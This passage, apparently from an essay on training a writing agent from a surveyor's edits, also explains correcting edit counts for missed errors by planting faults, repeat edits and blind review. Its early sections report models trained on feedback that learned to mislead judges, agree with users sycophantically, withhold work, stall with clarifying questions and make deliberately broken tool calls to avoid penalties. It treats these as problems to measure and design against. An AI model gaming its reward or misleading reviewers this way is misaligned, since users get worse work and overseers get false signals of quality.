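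| Task | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, score built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general score | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass the few simple tests the judges wrote.

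Later work has weakened this result a good deal. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The scoring model never saw the stories. Since the model in training usually couldn't find the right answer and the scorer couldn't have recognised it, the model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. However, they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

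*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they deliberately withheld the story from the scorer because people with little time can't check a long source either. That is hard to accept as a description of ordinary training, since the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice, but it does describe some offices fairly. The surveyor's agent can usually avoid corrections most easily by getting the facts right if it has her site notes, but if it lacks them and she rarely checks, a plausible guess avoids corrections just as well.

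The critics don't dispute the general danger. They say that optimising for feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, has already led to misleading behaviour in real products, and edits are feedback from users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of one way this can happen. To a first approximation, if answers that endorse the user's stated belief already earn more reward on average than those that don't, training on that reward makes the model endorse such beliefs more often. The same would apply if the model were rewarded for needing fewer edits. If the surveyor mentions that she suspects the foundations, she will probably rewrite a draft that blames the drains and leave one that agrees with her, even when the drains are at fault.

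### Fewer attempts

An agent can also avoid corrections by not trying. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its suggestion model Tab on what programmers accept and reject. They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

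0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model trained on these rewards learns to make no suggestion below that threshold. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would move the threshold to 10%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on the suggestion's size, among other things.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. They therefore got almost exactly as many useful suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. As with Al Awad and colleagues' filter, withholding suggestions can raise the acceptance rate by itself. Dropping 210 suggestions that programmers would have rejected raises it by almost 27%. No model withholds only the suggestions that would be rejected,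 so some of the suggestions probably got better too.

When an inline code suggestion is likely to be bad, showing nothing helps the programmer, because a bad suggestion breaks concentration and typing the line takes seconds. The surveyor, however, has asked for a letter. An agent trained on the same rewards would give her a blank page if it estimated only a 20% chance that she would accept its draft, and an edit log would show no corrections.

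Something similar happened with Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways the model learned to avoid penalties during training on live use. Part of its reward depended on the code edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Cursor had also been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those calls as failures.

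An office could easily repeat the second mistake. If its system ignores drafts that the surveyor closes without using, it penalizes the agent for a decent draft that needs three corrections but not for one so bad that she starts again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training, unlike a benchmark, has a built-in defence against cheating. People trying to get work done soon complain when the model cheats, and each complaint helps the company repair the reward. In a comparison with the earlier model, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The defence is convincing for tricks that get in people's way, such as endless questions, but much weaker for a missing sentence or a well-hidden error, because users don't complain about faults they haven't noticed.

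### The case for learning from edits anyway

Edits are still useful for training because they require no extra work from the surveyor, concern her own letters, and keep coming when her rules change or the agent develops a new bad habit. Few other sources of evidence have all three advantages.

How much gaming matters also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and keeps whatever lowers the measured editing effort, which is how Composer came to ask so many questions. CIPHER instead infers what her edits have in common and records it in notes, so it is less likely to find a way to game the measure, and she can delete a note such as "whimsical". Its main weakness, as described earlier, is that it treats her silence as agreement.

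The amount of data required supports the same conclusion. Misra and colleagues trained on at least 10,000 emails, and a surveyor who sends 200 letters a year would need at least 50 years to produce that many examples. Cursor pools the behaviour of many programmers, so its models learn what programmers in general tolerate. CIPHER used 200 rounds, which the surveyor's letters would supply in one year.

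The main alternative to learning from the surveyor's edits is learning from what she writes unaided. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a method called PROSE that infers preferences from texts the user wrote alone, then discards any preference that the user's other texts don't support. It beat CIPHER by 33%, although a language model again played the user and another judged the results. Texts written alone avoid one of the worst problems with edits, because no draft has influenced them. The surveyor could start with twenty years of old letters, but she'll write fewer like them now that she has an agent. The letters also predate the agent, so if it starts adding a cheerful summary to the end of every report, they won't show whether she minds. The first evidence will probably be that she deletes it.

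## Correcting the edit count for one person

Medical tests miss some people who have a disease and flag some who don't, and the surveyor's edits err in the same two ways. Epidemiologists have a short formula for estimating the true number of cases from the test results. It also works for edits if someone measures how often the surveyor makes each kind of mistake.

### An edit as a test result

A researcher first divides the drafts into passages, such as sentences, and records which ones she edited, leaving out edits she made for unrelated reasons such as a client's phone call. The formula uses four rates:

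- *p*, the true departure rate, is the share of passages that depart from her standard.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the share of those departures that she notices and edits.
- *f*, the false-edit rate, is the share of passages already meeting her standard that she edits anyway.
- *r*, the edit rate, is the share of all passages that she edits.

The log records only *r*. In the letter to Mr Hale, four of the five sentences contained a departure. She edited three of those four and also the one sentence without a departure, so *d* is three out of four and *f* is one out of one. One letter is far too little to estimate either value. These figures exclude the missing line about the insurer, because a missing sentence isn't a passage. To include omissions, the researcher has to list what each letter should contain and count each missing item as a passage open to editing.

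Her edits consist of the departures she catches and the good passages she changes anyway:

r = pd + (1 − p)f

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen introduced this adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the share of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

Suppose that 15% of the agent's passages depart from her standard all year, and that she always edits 2% of the good ones. In January she reads carefully and catches 80% of the departures. By June she has come to trust the agent and catches 40%. For every 200 passages, the figures are:

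| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that depart from her standard | 30 | 30 |
| Departures she edits | 24 | 12 |
| Good passages she edits | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Edit rate, *r* | 13.7% | 7.7% |
| Corrected departure rate, *p* | 0.117 ÷ 0.78 = 15% | 0.057 ÷ 0.38 = 15% |

Her edit rate has fallen by 44%, though the agent hasn't improved. The formula recovers the true 15% in both months, but only because it uses each month's own detection rate. If the researcher used January's *d* for June, the corrected rate for June would be 7.3%, and the agent would seem to have halved its faults.

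When *d* and *f* stay the same, the raw edit rate rises and falls with the departure rate. If one agent's departure rate is 10 points higher than another's, her edit rate for that agent is 10 × (*d* − *f*) points higher. The difference is 7.8 points at her January level of attention and 3.8 at her June level, so inattention makes the gap look smaller but doesn't reverse it.

False edits become more of a problem as the agent improves. In January, about 88% of the passages she edited contained a departure from her standard. If only 2% of all passages contained one and she read just as carefully, 45% of the passages she edited would contain a departure, and the rest would already have been fine.

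### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The standard error of the corrected rate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

√(r(1 − r) ÷ n) ÷ (d − f)

Here *n* is the number of passages, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 200 passages, or about ten weeks of her letters, the margin is ±0.06 in January and ±0.10 in June, so June's departure rate could be from 5% to 25%. The margin is wider in June because the formula divides by d − f, which shrinks when she catches a smaller share of the departures. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies the chance variation in her edits.

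Those margins assume that the researcher knows *d* and *f* exactly. In practice both are estimates from limited data, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a longer formula that allows for this. Applied to the surveyor, it gives these margins:

| How the researcher knows *d* and *f* | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | ±0.06 | ±0.10 |
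| From 50 known departures and 200 good passages | ±0.07 | ±0.12 |
| From 20 known departures and 50 good passages | ±0.08 | ±0.16 |

In the worst case, June's interval runs from zero to 31%, which is hardly worth reporting.

In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, a poor estimate of *f* made the corrected result very uncertain. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the researchers had estimated the false-positive rate from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. When departures are rare, a small error in *f* can outweigh all other sources of error.

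The formula can also give impossible answers. The surveyor's edit rate should lie between *f* and *d*, but if she edits 1% of passages in a quiet month and the researcher has measured *f* at 2%, the corrected departure rate is negative. This may be chance, or the measured *f* may no longer apply to her. If *d* and *f* are equal, the formula gives no answer, because her edits don't depend on whether a passage meets her standards.

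Even the table's margins are probably too narrow. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, and compares several alternatives. The calculation also treats every passage as independent, but when she hurries through a letter, she is likely to miss everything in it.

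### A model from translation

Few studies measure what editors miss as well as what they change. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, did both with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. They wanted to know whether highlighting possible errors helps, and ran the study in five stages:

1. Six translators corrected the machine translations in their usual software. The researchers used the edits that at least two of the three translators in each language made as one set of highlights.
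2. In a *pretask*, 24 other translators corrected a few texts under identical conditions. The researchers grouped them as fast, average or slow, then randomly assigned people from each group to one of four conditions: no highlights, or one of three kinds.
3. Over the next two weeks, these 24 corrected the main set of social media posts and medical abstracts, in which the researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a missing "not" or a wrong number.
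4. In a *post-task*, all 24 corrected a few more texts without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person.
5. The remaining 12 translators marked the errors in 148 segments, in both the machine's version and every edited version, and scored each version from 0 to 100.

Translators without highlights edited 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights edited 60–63%. One automatic method highlighted all 13 errors, but translators who saw its highlights edited only 60% of them.

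The average hides large differences between errors. Without highlights, all six translators fixed one planted addition, but three of the four wrong acronyms were not fixed by anyone. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researcher plants, and it would have been very low here if all 13 had been acronyms.

The study also shows why the surveyor's rates have to come from her own work. A statistical model of editing time that included the text's length, language and subject explained 41% of the variation. Adding factors such as the translator and the segment raised that to 93%. Sarti and colleagues also found that whether someone left a segment completely unedited depended strongly on the translator. The effect of highlights varied too. Italian translators who had them edited more than twice as much as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who had them edited about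 a third less.

Translators did not get much faster during the task, which the researchers attributed to its simplicity and the translators' skill. Practice therefore seems to have had little effect on speed, which makes before-and-after comparisons easier to trust, although the translators' attention may still have varied. Faster translators improved the texts about as much as slower ones, so someone who edits quickly may still be editing carefully.

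The post-task would be especially useful in an office. When the surveyor starts using the agent, the researcher could set aside some of its drafts without showing them to her. A year later, she would edit them along with new drafts. If she edited 14% of passages in the drafts she saw at the start and now edits 8% of passages in the ones set aside, she has changed, because the same agent wrote both sets. The quality ratings would need more adaptation, because she would have to give them herself.

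### Planting departures to measure detection

To estimate *d*, the researcher puts known departures into her drafts and counts how many she edits. Airports test security screeners in a similar way. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' results predicted how well they detected real prohibited items carried by undercover testers, so how often someone catches planted faults can indicate how well they catch real ones.

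With about 100 images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of their variation reflected real differences between screeners. The surveyor isn't being ranked against anyone, so the margin of error is what matters for her. If her true catch rate is 40% of departures, a test with 100 planted departures would measure it to within about 10 percentage points either way, and a test with 20 would measure it to within about 21.

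She sends about 1,000 sentences a year. If departures were planted in 2.9% of them, the rate at which the airport's software aimed to add threats to bags, she would meet 29 a year and need more than three years to reach 100. Planting more would speed this up but would also change the result, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and a surveyor who finds something wrong in every letter will start reading more carefully.

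The cost-benefit rule for editing also implies that the surveyor's detection rate should fall as the agent improves. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates this effect for a worker who checks drafts. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if missed. By Lijo's formulas, the worker should catch about 92% of errors when one draft in ten is faulty, 58% when one in 50 is, and only 15% when one in 100 is. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of the true number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may behave differently, but the surveyor's detection rate will probably change when the agent gets a major upgrade, so the researcher should measure it again.

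The planted departures also need to vary in how obvious they are. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted errors of four types, each in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form, and spread the 12 errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy had unnaturally many. The systems generally detected more errors as severity rose. In the surveyor's letters, "can confirm" in place of "think" might be a subtle departure, a price in a first letter a clear one, and another client's name a blatant one. The researcher would also delete some lines that the surveyor always includes.

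### Why planted faults may be easier to spot

A researcher can plant only faults that somebody already knows about, and the surveyor may well miss breaches of her unstated rules more often than planted ones. The researcher could put back faults that the surveyor corrected in past edits, but she has already shown she can notice those. Faults that she missed at first and found later, on a slow rereading, would be a better test.

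Planted faults can also look out of place. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A researcher who inserts a wrong sentence into a letter may leave a similar clue, such as a slight change of tone, while an agent's own mistake usually fits the text around it.

Real mistakes can be hard to see. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people edited AI-written descriptions of videos. One draft described a circle as drawn around the centre of a neuron, but it was drawn around the centre of the neuron's dendritic section. Most editors left some subtle errors like this uncorrected.

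Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and all seven they missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. People seem to have the same difficulty, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes. If the researcher plants only wrong statements, the surveyor's detection rate will look better than it is.

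This can bias the correction badly. If she catches 60% of planted departures in June but only 40% of real ones, the formula gives a departure rate of 9.8% when the true rate is 15%. The formula can also give too high a rate if the planted errors are harder to spot than the real ones. The wrong acronyms in QE4PE, for example, were probably harder to spot than most errors a machine makes.

### Burden and consent

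If the surveyor misses a planted wrong date, the letter could go to Mr Hale with the error in it. Airport software avoids this problem by removing the false image as soon as the screener reports it, and the screener then has to inspect the bag again. Letter software would have to hold each letter when she presses send, remove the planted fault and tell her about it. She would then have to reread the letter, and the feedback may make her more careful with the next one. Practice letters would be safer, but she might read them differently because nobody is waiting for them.

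She also has to agree to the test. It is reasonable to tell her that some drafts over the next few months will contain deliberate faults, without saying which. The translators in QE4PE gave informed consent, and airport screeners know they are being tested. Knowing about the test probably makes people more alert, so the measured detection rate may be higher than on an ordinary day. Spreading the faults over several months should reduce this effect, because few people can stay on guard that long.

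Her employer's access to the results can also affect how the surveyor edits. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many projected images they catch. If she expected the same treatment, she might edit anything that looked faintly suspicious, which would raise both *d* and *f* and make her edits a poor guide to what she wants.

### Returning her own work as a draft

Measuring the false-edit rate, *f*, requires passages that already meet her standard. The simplest source is her own finished letters, with new names and dates, presented as though the agent had written them. If she changes four of 200 sentences in these letters, *f* is 2%.

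She has to approve those sentences first, because her old letters contain many closing formulas that she dislikes. If she deletes one, she is correcting a faulty passage, and counting that as a false edit would make *f* too high.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of patients' hospital stays to meet a set quality standard. Some were AI drafts, and others were the summaries physicians had written for those patients. Both needed substantial editing, and the physicians' summaries needed more. This shows that finished text can still need substantial editing, but it doesn't measure how often people change their own good sentences, because the junior doctors were editing other people's work.

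Zubeldia and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured false alarms on papers with no planted errors. Real papers already contain mistakes, so the researchers checked each reported problem before counting it as a false alarm. The surveyor could do the same by judging the original sentences again a few weeks later.

Her own prose may still give too low a figure, because she may leave her own phrasing alone but edit an equally acceptable sentence that sounds machine-written. To allow for this, the researcher should also include AI-written sentences that she has approved on careful review. She might also recognise her own letters, so older ones about ordinary jobs are best.

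### Editing the same draft twice

The researcher can also give her the same draft again after some weeks, without her first corrections. If she has the same chance of catching each departure both times, and one attempt doesn't affect the other, the share of passages she edits on both occasions is:

b = pd² + (1 − p)f²

With the figures from the worked example, 200 passages would give roughly these results:

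| | January's attention | June's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Passages edited both times | 19 | 5 |
| Passages edited once | 16 | 21 |
| Share of her first edits that she repeats | 70% | 32% |

A drop from 70% to 32% is a warning that her attention has slipped. If the researcher already knows *f*, the repeat also gives an estimate of *d* without planting anything:

d = (b − fr) ÷ (r − f)

For June, this gives 0.40, as it should.

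This method fails if she misses the same things every time. Suppose she never notices half of the departures, such as missing lines, and catches 80% of the rest. Her edit rate is 7.7%, exactly as in June, but the repeat test now gives a detection rate of about 82% and a departure rate of about 7%. Both she and the agent seem better than they are because the test can't detect departures she never notices. Repeat editing can reveal lapses of attention, but only planted departures or a slower review will reveal a consistent blind spot.

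An inconsistent edit may be a lapse, but the first edit may also have been a whim, or the person's standard may have changed between the two edits, in which case the researcher should use the later version.

### Checks that don't depend on editing

Every method so far infers her standard from what she edits. She can also judge the text directly, which is slower but requires fewer assumptions.

One way is for the surveyor to compare her edited letters, blind, with letters she wrote without the agent. Baumler and colleagues compared edited drafts with the same people's unassisted writing, but they measured similarity of style, whereas the surveyor would judge whether each letter was good enough to sign. For each new job, she flips a coin to decide whether to write alone or edit a draft. Some months later, she reads the finished letters in mixed order, with no sign of which ones she wrote alone,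 and marks any that she wouldn't sign.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a similar design at Kyoto University Hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 21 eye doctors, 17 of whom finished, to write documents for six simulated patients from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Assessors then judged these documents and the unedited drafts without knowing which was which.

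Lijo suggests reporting the difference in faults, which the paper calls *excess escaped defects*. If the surveyor rejected 12% of her assisted letters and 7% of her unassisted ones, the excess would be 5 points. Subtracting the unassisted rate avoids attributing to the agent mistakes she would make on her own. But with 40 letters of each kind, the margin of error is about 13 points, so only a large difference would be detectable. She may also recognise the letters she wrote herself, which would undo the blinding.

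Her own letters can also help show whether an omission from a draft is a departure. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. The researchers then checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same patients, and found that the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 notes. Counting every omission as a fault would have held the AI to a stricter standard than most of the physicians held themselves. If the surveyor always includes the line about the insurer when she writes alone, its absence from a draft is probably a departure.

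The other direct check is for her to slowly review the drafts of 40 letters a second time. The letters are picked at random, including ones whose drafts she sent unedited or threw away. Marking every departure takes her about five minutes a letter, or a little over three hours in total. Comparing these marks with her original edits gives *p*, *d* and *f* from real departures rather than planted ones.

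AI reviewers could help by listing possible faults for the surveyor to accept or reject. Using several is worthwhile, because Litvak's best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. However, Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and any careful reader would object to the planted errors. A reviewer would need a list of the surveyor's rules to find most of the faults specific to her standards.

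The slow review, if she is willing to do it, gives a better estimate of the departure rate than the corrected edit count. With 200 passages and a departure rate of 15%, the review's margin is about ±0.05. At June's level of attention, the corrected count has a margin of about ±0.09 even with a full year of edits, if *d* and *f* come from that same review. The formula is more useful in the months between reviews, when her edits are the only evidence, but only if her attention hasn't changed much since the last review.

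A run of clean reviews could eventually justify reading less. Lijo points out that it takes roughly 3 ÷ *q* faultless drafts in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is no higher than *q*. To have that confidence that no more than one draft in 100 contains a departure, the surveyor would have to review about 300 drafts slowly and find no faults. At 200 letters a year, that would take 18 months, and the count would have to start again whenever the agent or her standard changed.
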